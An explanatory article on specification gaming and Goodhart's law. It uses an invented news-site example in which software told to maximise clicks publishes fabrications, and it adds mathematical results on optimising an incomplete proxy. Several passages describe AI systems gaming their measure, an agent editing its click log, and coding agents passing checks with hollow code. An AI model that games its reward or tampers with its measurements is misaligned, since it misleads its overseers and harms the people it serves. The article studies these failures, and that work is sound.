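# Specification gaming and the website-clicks example: how an optimiser told to raise a metric can produce misinformation

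## The website-clicks example and the terms it needs

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose. The term is used in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where engineers give a program a number to maximise and sometimes find that it has raised the number in a way they didn't want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the human example of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing. In the website-clicks example, a site's owner tells a system to raise the number of clicks, and the system ends up publishing falsehoods because readers click on them more often than on accurate reports. This is also an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a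 target.

### From informed readers to a click count

Suppose the owner of a news website wants readers to come away well informed and the site to still be in business in ten years. The owner has no easy way to measure how much readers learn, and must wait ten years to find out whether the site survives. Clicks are easier to measure, because the server logs each one within seconds at almost no cost. In the past, clicks have also roughly tracked what the owner cares about, since useful stories drew more of them than useless ones. So the owner tells a piece of software to make the number of clicks as large as possible.

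The software tries out stories and headlines, records the clicks, and does more of whatever worked. Some of the stories are false. A false story can be more surprising than a true one because its author isn't limited to the facts. This example assumes that the false stories draw more clicks, though whether they do so with real audiences is an empirical question. The software therefore publishes more of them. It has not malfunctioned, and it has no goal of harming readers. The owner never mentioned accuracy, perhaps because the human editors who used to do the job took it for granted.

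The owner's two wishes make up the true objective, which is what the designer or owner wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The click count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. The software is an optimiser, a term for any process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. A business can also be an optimiser, such as a content farm, which produces web pages in bulk to earn advertising money from page views.

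The specification is everything the optimiser receives to define success, including the measure, the rules about what the site may publish, and the environment in which the system trains. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" in this broad sense and point out that the false assumptions in a specification are often details the designer never thought of. Engagement means all countable user reactions to content: clicks, likes, shares, replies and viewing time. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it.

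*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes three levels of specification. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants. The design specification is the proxy the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system does when it runs. For the website, these would be "keep readers informed and the site alive", "maximise clicks" and "publish whatever surprises people, true or not". The owner can directly observe only the revealed specification, by reading the front page.

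An owner might not read it closely for some time. Rudner and Toner observe that people usually notice crude specification problems, such as a simulated robot exploiting a bug in its simulator, before they deploy the system. They worry more about problems that may become apparent only over long periods or at large scale. The website's problem is slow to appear, because clicks go up on the first day and the loss of trust comes later. Jones (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, an introductory text for a course on AI safety, describes a similar case in which social media companies maximise engagement for advertising profit, their platforms promote clickbait and misinformation, and advertisers leave.

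### A worked case with invented numbers

The invented figures in the table below describe four ways of covering the same event. "Value to readers" is in arbitrary points per 1,000 views, and a negative value means readers end up worse informed than before.

| Option | Clicks per 1,000 views | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accurate report | 20 | +10 |
| Accurate report with a vivid headline | 35 | +12 |
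| Exaggerated story | 60 | −3 |
| Fabricated story | 90 | −20 |

In the first case, the site can publish only the two accurate reports, perhaps because its editors reject anything untrue. The optimiser compares their click figures, 20 and 35, and picks the one with the vivid headline. Readers get +12, the highest value in the table. An owner who audited the click count at this stage would be satisfied with it, since the report with more clicks is also better for readers.

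If the exaggerated story is added to the options, the optimiser switches to it because it gets 60 clicks rather than 35, and the value to readers drops from +12 to −3. If the fabricated story is added as well, the optimiser switches again. Clicks rise to 90, more than two and a half times what the vivid headline got, and value falls to −20. Choosing by clicks gave the best of the original two options but gives the worst of the four, even though the definition of the measure and the owner's instruction stayed the same and only the list of options grew.

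A longer list does little harm by itself. Someone who chose among the four options at random would give readers an average value of −0.25, which is close to zero. The −20 comes from a search that reliably finds the option with the most clicks, which in this example is also the option with the least value to readers. So the harm depends on how capable the optimiser is as well as on the measure. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about learning algorithms. They say that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the one the designer intended, while a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to the intended one. They conclude that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

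If the owner adds a rule against fabrication, the optimiser moves to the option with the next-highest click count, the exaggerated story, and readers get −3. That is 17 points better than before but still 15 points below the vivid headline. A second rule, against exaggeration, would close that gap, but it is harder to write because vivid and exaggerated headlines differ by degree.

Another fix would be to count clicks over ten years instead of one day. Readers who feel cheated stop coming back, so the fabricated story might no longer get the most clicks. But the optimiser would then have to learn from a signal that arrives very late. Rudner and Toner list this among the general obstacles to a good specification, because machine learning systems struggle to reach even simple objectives when these take a long time or many decisions in sequence.

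### Ranking, writing and running the site

The example does not yet specify what kind of system the owner uses. Its three versions differ in which rows of the table the optimiser can reach.

In one version, the system writes nothing and only ranks existing articles, deciding which appear at the top of the page. It can promote a fabricated story only if somebody has supplied one. If it ranks a newspaper's own archive and the reporters are honest, the worst it can do is promote the most lurid accurate articles. On a platform where anyone may post, people supply stories that fit all four rows without any prompting from the ranking system.

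In another version the system writes the articles. A language model (a program that generates text) produces stories, and its developers adjust it towards stories that score well. They may score the stories by real clicks or with a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and whose predictions serve as the reward for training the first. This system can always fabricate stories, in any quantity. A reward model also adds a second stand-in, because predicted reactions stand for real ones, which already stand for informed readers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes what can go wrong at that extra step. Early in training, a high score goes together with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training, where superficial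 features dominate the score.

In the broadest version of the example, an AI agent runs the whole site. It commissions and publishes articles, changes the layout, spends a budget and has access to the server. This agent could also do things that the table does not list, such as buy automated traffic, place buttons where visitors press them by accident, or edit the click log. Krakovna and colleagues call the last of these reward tampering. Any task specification exists in physical form, on a computer or in people's heads, so an agent that acts in the real world may be able to change it, although designers commonly assume that it cannot. Their example of influencing people is a traffic system that scores well by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. A website agent could similarly cultivate readers who click on anything.

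Wang and colleagues sort such behaviour by what the system exploits. At the lowest level, it exploits surface features that correlate with high scores, and a lurid headline would belong there. At the highest, it exploits the environment itself, including logs and tests. An agent that edits its click log games the specification without publishing anything false. Misinformation is therefore one possible result of maximising clicks, and the likely one where falsehood is the easiest way to get them.

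### What counts as specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The website system meets both conditions because it raises clicks, as specified, but leaves readers worse informed, which the owner did not intend. The researchers attribute gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that gaming is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximises a score.

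Krakovna's 2018 list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, reserves the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a suboptimal solution, and says that the category is somewhat vague. The 2020 article places unexpected solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and says that its authors have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable ones. In the invented table, the vivid headline is the kind of clever solution the owner hoped for, the fabricated story is a plain hack, and the exaggerated story could be classed as either.

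Three neighbouring problems can produce the same false article on the same front page:

- A factual error is a falsehood that nobody's score depends on: the reporter or the language model got something wrong, and the correct version would have served the measure just as well.
- An owner who wants clicks at any cost has received exactly the intended outcome, so the fault lies in the owner's aims. Rudner and Toner treat a malicious or indifferent designer as a separate source of harm, and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise keep apart the case of companies that accept known risks for profit.
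- A system may also learn a goal other than the one it was trained on, even from a correct specification, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, treat as a failure distinct from specification gaming.

The last of these is the least intuitive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a video-game agent whose only reward is for collecting a coin. The agent learns to go to the end of the level instead, because reaching the end and collecting the coin went together during training. A website system would do something similar if it learned to promote one politician while stories about him drew the clicks, then kept promoting him after the clicks stopped. It would then serve neither the owner's proxy nor the owner's true objective. Jones calls the true goal X, the proxy that the designer specifies X′, and the goal that the system's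 actions imply X″. Specification gaming exploits a gap between X and X′, while the coin agent shows a gap between X′ and X″. Jones adds that real failures can be ambiguous or involve both gaps.

The boundary between specification gaming and factual error is not sharp either. A language model trained only to predict the next word correctly often generates false statements, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes these in its discussion of specification gaming. This is arguably reasonable, because predicting text is a proxy for giving sensible answers and does not measure truth. But a false statement that does not raise the score looks more like a mistake, and the website's owner cannot tell which it is from the article alone. The owner would have to check whether the system publishes fewer falsehoods when they no longer raise the score.

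The definition also does not depend on what the system knows. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on more advanced AI, does make that distinction. It uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and "mistake" for cases where the system does not know that its outputs will lead to such harm. It interprets "knowing" very broadly, so that even a learned "instinctive" bias can qualify. A ranking system that has only processed click patterns may have no representation of truth, and it would be odd to say that it knows a story is false. A language model that writes the story may well contain the correct facts. Both systems game the specification under Krakovna and colleagues' definition.

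### "Reward hacking" beside "specification gaming"

Much of the recent literature uses the term reward hacking instead. The two terms overlap so much that some authors make no distinction. Jones, for example, lists both, along with "Goodharting", as names for the same problem. Krakovna's 2018 list more usefully treats specification gaming as the wider category, which includes both learning agents that hack their reward function and evolutionary algorithms that game their measure of fitness. Reward hacking is then specification gaming where the measure is a reward signal used to train or score an AI system. A language model that learns to invent stories because its training rewards clicks is reward hacking. A human editor who invents the same stories to earn a bonus per click is gaming a specification but not reward hacking, because no reward signal trains him.

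Papers use these terms differently, so readers have to check what each paper means by them. Wang and colleagues use reward hacking as an umbrella term and list specification gaming and goal misgeneralization among its synonyms or closely related terms, although Shah, Varma and colleagues contrast goal misgeneralization with specification gaming.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, by contrast splits reward hacking into distinct mechanisms: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting the visible test cases, manipulating the environment in which the program runs, and putting too little effort into qualities that nobody measures. The survey warns against pooling these into one rate. The website example is closest to the last mechanism. Its mildest form would be a site that stops checking facts because checking costs money and earns no clicks. A high rate of cheating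 on programming tests is therefore weak evidence about how often a system would neglect accuracy.

### Where the example comes from

The example has no known first author, and several texts contain close variants that differ in what goes wrong. In Rudner and Toner's 2021 version, companies such as Facebook and YouTube use machine learning to keep users engaged, measured by time on the site or the probability of clicking a link. The systems learn to serve disinformation or extremist content because certain groups of users find it highly engaging. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the phenomenon proxy gaming. In its version, the metric is the time users spend on a platform, and the result is enraging, exaggerated and addictive content. Jones's version, in which the advertisers leave, followed in 2024.

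An older argument about clicks is easy to confuse with these. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes algorithms that maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. He argues that the best way for such an algorithm to raise that probability is to change users' preferences until the users become more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage. The harm Russell has in mind is this change in users, and his argument would hold even if every item were true.

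These texts all concern systems that select content for users, but they assume different true objectives. In Jones's text, companies want advertising profit. Rudner and Toner suppose that the platform would like engagement without radicalised users, and the 2023 overview appeals to what most people want from social media. A platform could make its advertising profit without giving most people what they want, so whether this counts as specification gaming depends on whose intention defines the true objective.

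## Goodhart's law and four ways a click count stops tracking value

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. He meant it partly as a joke, and it was about a failed attempt to control the money supply. Other writers later turned it into a general rule about targets.

### A money equation that stopped working

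A demand-for-money function is an equation that predicts how much money people and firms will hold, given their incomes and current interest rates. Goodhart and Crockett studied this relationship for the United Kingdom in *The importance of money* (1970). Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that it looked quite stable, both for M1, a narrow measure of money, and for M3, a broader one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank of England preferred M3 as its main measure of monetary conditions.

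This finding supported a change of policy. The authorities had limited bank lending directly for most of the period since 1939. The Bank argued that if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, the authorities could control money growth through interest rates and drop the limits. In 1971 they made this change and also ended the cartel through which the large banks fixed their rates. M3 then grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent in the first half of 1973/74. The equation for M3 had failed within a couple of years, while the equation for M1 still worked.

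Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, attributes much of the failure to a change in the gap between the rate banks charged borrowers and the rate they paid depositors. Under the cartel, this gap had stayed constant throughout the period of the data, so nobody could estimate what would happen if it changed. After 1971 the banks competed for business by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap, and the gap sometimes became negative. A company could then profit by borrowing money and depositing it at another bank. Such loans raised M3 without changing what the company produced or bought. Goodhart still thinks much of the growth in M3 was artificial in this sense, though he accepts that there was also an unsustainable boom.

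Similar equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart noticed that the failure was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's 1997 retelling is blunter, mentioning only governments and omitting the words "tend to".

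### From monetary policy to any target

Campbell's law, from the social scientist Donald Campbell, is closely related to Goodhart's and arguably older, as Manheim and Garrabrant note. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" that it monitors. Goodhart's wording doesn't mention this damage to the social processes. For example, a news reporter judged by clicks might corrupt the count by clicking on her own articles, but she might also make the journalism itself worse by giving up slow investigations.

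Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote this in a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000), on a University of Cambridge web page about the law, points out that she was following a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin, and that her version is shorter and more general than Goodhart's.

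Strathern's sentence is also broader than Goodhart's claim, which was about a relationship between two quantities, such as M3 and national income, that an authority tries to exploit. Her sentence applies to any measure and any target, and taken literally it is false. If the developers of a chess program want it only to win games, the number of games it wins remains a good measure however hard the program pursues it, because winning is itself the goal.

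The phrase "good measure" is also vague. Goodhart's claim implies that once the owner targets clicks, the owner can no longer use clicks to tell which stories are useful. It does not imply that the stories get worse, though they do in the website example.

Goodhart's law is closer to the Lucas critique in economics than to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics. McIntyre compares it to the uncertainty principle on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it, but a site can log clicks for years without harm if nothing depends on the total. The Lucas critique says that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy may not survive. An unsigned blog post, *Goodhart's law* (2018), written in the first person as if by Goodhart, links the critique to the law. It adds that the authorities may misbehave too, because after setting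 a target they want to report success and may overlook manipulation. A site manager with a click target has the same reason not to look for automated traffic.

### A more exact definition

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their model, a "regulator" has a goal that gives every possible state of a system some value, but does not know enough to act on it directly, so it uses a proxy score and allows only states that score above a threshold. For the website, the regulator is the owner, the states are articles, and the threshold is the number of clicks an article needs to stay on the front page. A higher threshold puts more pressure on the proxy. The relationship between goal and proxy can then fail through four mechanisms, which often occur together.

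### Regressional: clicks as value plus noise

Let V be an article's value to readers, and let E be the effect of everything else on its clicks, such as a striking photograph or a slow news day. Clicks are then U = V + E. All three are measured relative to the average article, so each has a mean of 0. Suppose V and E are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with variances of 1 and 4 respectively.

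The variance of U is 1 + 4 = 5, so value accounts for only a fifth of the variation in clicks. With normal distributions, the expected V for an article with u clicks is u multiplied by the covariance of U and V and divided by the variance of U. Because E is independent of V, that covariance is just the variance of V, which is 1. So:

expected V, given U = u, is u × 1/5 = u/5

An article 5 units above average in clicks is therefore expected to be only 1 unit above average in value, and the other 4 units are noise. About one article in 80 gets at least this many clicks. An article ranked equally high by value would be 2.24 units above average, so the owner loses more than half of the possible gain by using clicks as a proxy. The popular article also has a 13 per cent chance of being below average in value.

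But expected value still rises with clicks. An article 10 units above average in clicks has an expected value of 2, which is more than 1. An owner who knows only the click counts should still pick the article with the most clicks, and readers benefit on average. This mechanism by itself explains why the chosen article tends to be less valuable than its clicks suggest, but not why it would harm readers.

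Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental Goodhart effect, because any inexact measure produces it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes it as the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Here that means dividing each click count by 5. This gives the owner realistic expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so the front page stays the same. The correction changes the ranking only if clicks are noisier for some kinds of article than for others. If the noise has a variance of 1 for local news and 9 for celebrity news, the owner should divide local clicks by 2 and celebrity clicks by 10. A local story with 4 units of clicks then has an expected value of 2 and should appear above a celebrity story with 10 units, whose expected value is 1.

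The steady rise depends on the normal distributions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on how often the goal and the measure differ by an extreme amount. If extreme differences are common enough, pushing the measure higher can be counter-productive. Even then, noise that is independent of value cannot make the articles that pass a click threshold worse on average than the pool they came from, because a better article is at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

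### Extremal: click counts outside the familiar range

The extremal mechanism operates when the optimiser pushes clicks beyond the range in which the owner saw clicks and value seem to rise together. In one of the two versions that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, the owner relies on a simplified relationship that is accurate only for ordinary articles. Suppose that an article with clicks u units above average has a value of u − u²/20. The value is 0.95 at 1 unit and 3.2 at 4 units, so a straight line with a slope of 0.8 fits fairly well between 0 and 4 units. At 30 units that line predicts a value of 24, but the true value is −15, because value peaks at 10 units and falls after that.

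In the other version, the relationship changes at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height differently in the lowest layer of the atmosphere than above it. A news site would have such a boundary if no accurate story could get more than, say, 50 clicks per 1,000 views. Every story above that level would be false, even if clicks were an excellent guide to quality below it.

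*Embedded Agency* compares the extremal mechanism to extrapolating beyond one's data, and rates it as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply with little warning. An owner who audits a thousand ordinary articles learns almost nothing about the articles the software will produce once it finds a way to double its clicks.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the same labels to AI agents that write software, but defines a regressional failure as a correlation that weakens under optimisation pressure. Its example is an agent that must make a program fast and produces code that is fast but unmaintainable. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a correlation that breaks only under high pressure as extremal. The 2026 paper uses "extremal" only for cases where more of the proxy makes the outcome worse, and its examples include 2,243 recorded runs in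 which agents passed an automatic check with hollow code.

### Causal: more clicks from the same reporting

Clicks and value may rise together because something else causes both. When a reporter spends a week on a story, readers learn more from it, and it also gets more clicks because other outlets link to it. Clicks are then a fair sign of value. But if the software raises clicks by sending alerts to readers' phones or enlarging the headline, the reporter has done no extra work and the article is no better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing pupils' grades.

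*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers are both long and good, so longer answers may tend to be better. A reward model can then learn to give longer answers higher scores, and a system that selects for those scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

An owner can also intervene on the shared cause, for example by making every reporter spend a full week on every story. Value and clicks both rise, but because all stories now get the same effort, the remaining differences in clicks track value much less closely than before. This is a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition because the measure has become less informative, even though readers are better off.

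The causal mechanism requires an intervention. Software that only chooses between articles by the clicks they received under identical conditions will not trigger it. But a ranking system has trouble keeping conditions identical, because an article gets more clicks simply for being at the top of the page. Software that treats those clicks as a sign of quality will keep the article there.

### Adversarial: other people who know the measure

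Manheim and Garrabrant call a failure adversarial if another agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's, causes it. Click farms, which sell clicks from paid workers or automated accounts, are an example. A publisher who knows that a site ranks articles by clicks can buy some, and the count for that publisher's articles then has little to do with readers.

An adversary can exploit a click count without altering it. Suppose that clicks depend partly on value and partly on how lurid an article is, and that a propagandist wants a false claim to spread. Lurid articles are at first no more likely than others to contain the claim, but the propagandist inserts it into the most lurid ones. When the site selects articles with many clicks, it also selects lurid ones, and so spreads the claim. Manheim and Garrabrant use a model of this kind to represent Campbell's law.

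"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" treats incentives separately, under the name "cobra effect". According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A site that pays its contributors by the click creates a similar motive. In the paper's model, the agent (here, a contributor) finds another cause of the metric that was constant or invisible when the regulator (the site owner) chose the metric. For example, automated clicks might have been so rare before the site paid anyone that the owner never thought about them.

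In Goodhart's own case, the gap between lending and deposit rates was such a cause. It was constant while he estimated his equations, but then the banks changed it and companies took advantage. The original law therefore mainly describes what this scheme calls the adversarial mechanism, although the banks and companies were pursuing profit and had no wish to harm the Bank of England. The authorities also contributed by ending the cartel. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed.

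*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional mechanism does not seem to be what the original law was about. The history of the 1970s partly answers the second objection. According to the unsigned post on Goodhart's law, each country tended to adopt whichever measure of money had been most stable until then. Some of that stability was probably luck, so one would expect the chosen measure to become less reliable later. But losing that luck would only make it as unreliable as the other measures, which would not explain why the chosen measures failed worst.

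### The mechanisms behind the fabricated story

Regressional noise is present on any site where clicks are an imperfect measure of value, but independent noise cannot explain why the fabricated story in the invented table gets the most clicks and has the lowest value. The extremal mechanism can explain this. In the owner's records, clicks went together with usefulness because human editors had already removed the false stories. The software searches among stories the editors would have rejected, and among those, more clicks go with less usefulness. This is a change of regime, and the editors' filter sets its boundary more than any particular number of clicks does.

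If the software writes the articles, the causal mechanism also applies. The software can attract readers by inventing surprising stories and skip the reporting that used to produce both clicks and value. This mechanism alone would leave value unchanged, as when a larger headline raises clicks, but invented stories also lower value by misinforming readers.

The adversarial mechanism requires another party, such as outsiders on an open platform who fabricate stories because they know clicks bring promotion. An AI agent that edits the click log is harder to classify. The edit is metric manipulation, a causal mechanism, if the agent is only the owner's tool, but it is adversarial if the agent has goals of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* classes any model that actively manipulates its proxy as adversarial, and describes the models in its 2022 experiments as too weak to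 do so.

A site owner could partly tell these mechanisms apart by checking the quality of a sample of articles. If the problem is extremal, clicks should still predict value among articles with ordinary click counts. If it is causal, clicks should still predict value among articles whose headline and position the software did not change. Bought clicks might show up as visits with no scrolling.

Each mechanism also calls for a different remedy. The owner could give no credit for clicks beyond the range of the old records. This would reduce the reward for fabrication, but a click farm could still sell clicks up to the limit. Keeping the ranking formula secret would hinder click farms but would not affect the owner's own software.

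### Where specification gaming and Goodhart's law differ

Some authors treat specification gaming as the same thing as Goodhart's law, or an instance of it. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), for example, includes a collection of specification-gaming cases among papers that investigate the law. This is correct for the website, because clicks tracked value until the owner made them a target.

Other cases of specification gaming have no earlier relationship that could break down. Suppose the owner of a new site, with no articles or readers, tells the software to publish ten articles a day, and it publishes ten blank pages. This is specification gaming because it satisfies the literal instruction, which didn't require articles to contain text, without achieving the intended outcome. But the owner had no earlier data in which the number of articles was correlated with value to readers.

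It seems better to say that Goodhart's law and specification gaming overlap than to treat every case of one as a case of the other. The blank pages could be classed as an extremal failure if the owner was relying on an unstated relationship. Among the things that a human editor would call articles, ten are usually more informative than none, and blank pages lie outside that range. This argument is consistent, but it stretches the law a long way. Anyone who gives an instruction assumes that the ordinary ways of following it would be acceptable, so every badly worded instruction would become a Goodhart effect. The law would then lose its distinctive claim that a measure with a good record can fail because people start to rely on it.

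Goodhart effects can also occur without specification gaming. An owner who picks articles by a noisy click count gets better articles than before, though not as good as one would expect from the clicks. An owner who makes every reporter spend a week on every story loses a useful measure but gets the intended result. The events that gave the law its name also do not fit the definition of specification gaming. Companies borrowed money to deposit it because they wanted the interest. They were not carrying out an instruction from the Bank of England, and they gained nothing from a higher M3 as such.

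The difference affects what an owner can check in advance. An owner can use old records to see how closely clicks tracked value, and a fresh sample of articles to see whether they still do. The owner of the new site could not learn about blank pages from such records, so somebody has to think of that possibility beforehand or look at what the software publishes.

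## Mathematical results on optimising an incomplete measure

Records and audits show how a measure has behaved so far. Several theorists have tried to prove, more generally, when optimising a proxy must eventually do harm. They replace the website with a simplified model in which the true objective has an exact value, called true utility or true reward, and the optimiser works only on the proxy.

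### A proxy that omits something

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe the world as a list of numerical attributes. True utility rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes, but it leaves out at least one. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, such as staff time or space on the page, so raising any of them uses some of that resource. Each attribute has a lower bound.

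An optimiser then changes the world step by step, while nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only two things about the optimiser's route. Every state along it must be feasible with the available resources, and the proxy must eventually reach its highest possible value, or grow without limit if it has none.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so true utility peaks at 20, when each is 5. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If the proxy is the sum of those two, it is highest when each is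 about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero, which gives a true utility of about 14.1. If the site had started with 2 for each attribute in the proxy and 6 for each of the others, maximising the proxy would have lowered its true utility from 16 to about 14.1.

Their first theorem generalises the two zeros. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. Suppose the proxy omits accuracy, but accuracy is still above its minimum in the final state. The optimiser could lower accuracy slightly and use the shared resource this frees to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would go up, so the state was not final. This argument holds however small the gain is, so the optimiser will reduce accuracy a lot for a tiny increase in the proxy.

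The argument holds only if accuracy and appeal compete for the same resources. On a news site they often do, since time spent checking a story can't be spent making it more exciting. If checking required no time or money and never made a story duller, cutting it would not raise the optimiser's metric.

### Accuracy and appeal on one budget

An invented example shows how true utility can rise before it falls. Let a be a site's accuracy and c its appeal. Both draw on the same limited resources, so a + c can be at most 10, and neither can go below zero. True utility is √a + √c, and the proxy is √c. The square roots represent diminishing returns. The first unit of accuracy adds 1 to true utility, while the fifth adds only 0.24.

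| State | Accuracy a | Appeal c | Proxy √c | True utility √a + √c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| Budget used up | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Later | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Later still | 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Nearly finished | 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.15 | 3.46 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At the start, 4 units of the budget are unused. The software puts them into appeal, which raises true utility from 3.24 to 4.47 while accuracy stays at 5. This is the best result the budget allows, because another unit of appeal would now add as much utility as another unit of accuracy.

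From then on, the software can raise appeal only by taking from accuracy. The first transfers reduce true utility only slightly, because accuracy and appeal are still nearly equal. Later transfers reduce it more, because accuracy is scarcer and each unit lost matters more, while appeal is already plentiful and each unit gained adds little. Almost two-thirds of the loss comes from losing the last unit of accuracy. The proxy rises throughout, so an owner who watched only the proxy would not see that true utility had begun to fall. True utility ends at 3.16, slightly below where it started.

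The early rise depends on the software using the idle budget first, but nothing in the proxy makes it do so. The state with no accuracy and 5 units of appeal has the same proxy value, 2.24, as the state with 5 units of each, but its true utility is only 2.24. A wasteful optimiser could move directly to the first state, and readers would never benefit.

### How large the loss can be

True utility in this case cannot fall below zero, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases with no such limit. Suppose accuracy can be negative, for stories that leave readers misinformed, and true utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−c), with a + c still at most 10. True utility is highest, at about −0.01, with 5 units of each. If accuracy can fall to −3, an optimiser that maximises only appeal ends with a = −3 and c = 13, and true utility is about −20. If accuracy can fall to −5, true utility ends at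 about −148.

According to the theorem, for any level of harm, optimising the proxy will end at least that badly if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy, provided that true utility and the budget together satisfy a condition called compactness, which requires that, for any level of utility, the affordable states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction makes the state either unaffordable or worse than the chosen level. Sufficiently strong diminishing returns guarantee compactness. The converse of the theorem also holds, so without compactness the guarantee of unlimited harm fails.

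Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, gives a simple case where the condition fails. Suppose true utility is a + 2c, where a is accuracy and c is appeal, and the budget limits a + c to at most 5. A unit of appeal is then always worth two units of accuracy, however little accuracy is left. Putting the whole budget into appeal therefore maximises both the proxy and true utility, so optimising the proxy does no harm.

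Neth accepts the mathematics but disputes that compactness explains why proxies fail, for two reasons. The condition is too weak because the loss also depends on the lower bounds, which may not be low. If the site in the table had started with a = 2 and c = 1, its true utility would have been 2.41, and maximising appeal would have raised it to 3.16. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor, yet the function in the table has a floor and true utility still falls.

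He prefers two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every state with the highest possible true utility has some omitted attribute above its minimum. By the first theorem, fully optimising the proxy then never gives the best result. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum at the start, and that every feasible state in which this attribute is at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing. The site in the table meets both conditions, since no state without accuracy can do better than 3.16. The site that starts at 2.41 meets only Minimal Balance.

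Neth's conditions also require less precise information about what the owner values. Compactness can hold for one utility function and fail for another that ranks all states in the same order. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. This seems an advantage, since many site owners could say which of two front pages is better, but few could put a number on how much they value an informed reader.

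The first theorem therefore still holds, and Neth's argument rests on it. He also points out that its proof never uses the assumption that true utility rises with the attributes in the proxy, so the theorem covers a proxy that has no value of its own, such as a click count that matters only because it used to correlate with something else. However, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem establishes that accuracy will fall to its minimum, which leaves only the question of whether a site with minimal accuracy is worse than the present one, and the condition assumes that it is. That assumption is plausible for most news sites, but it cannot be proved mathematically.

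### Hackable and unhackable proxies

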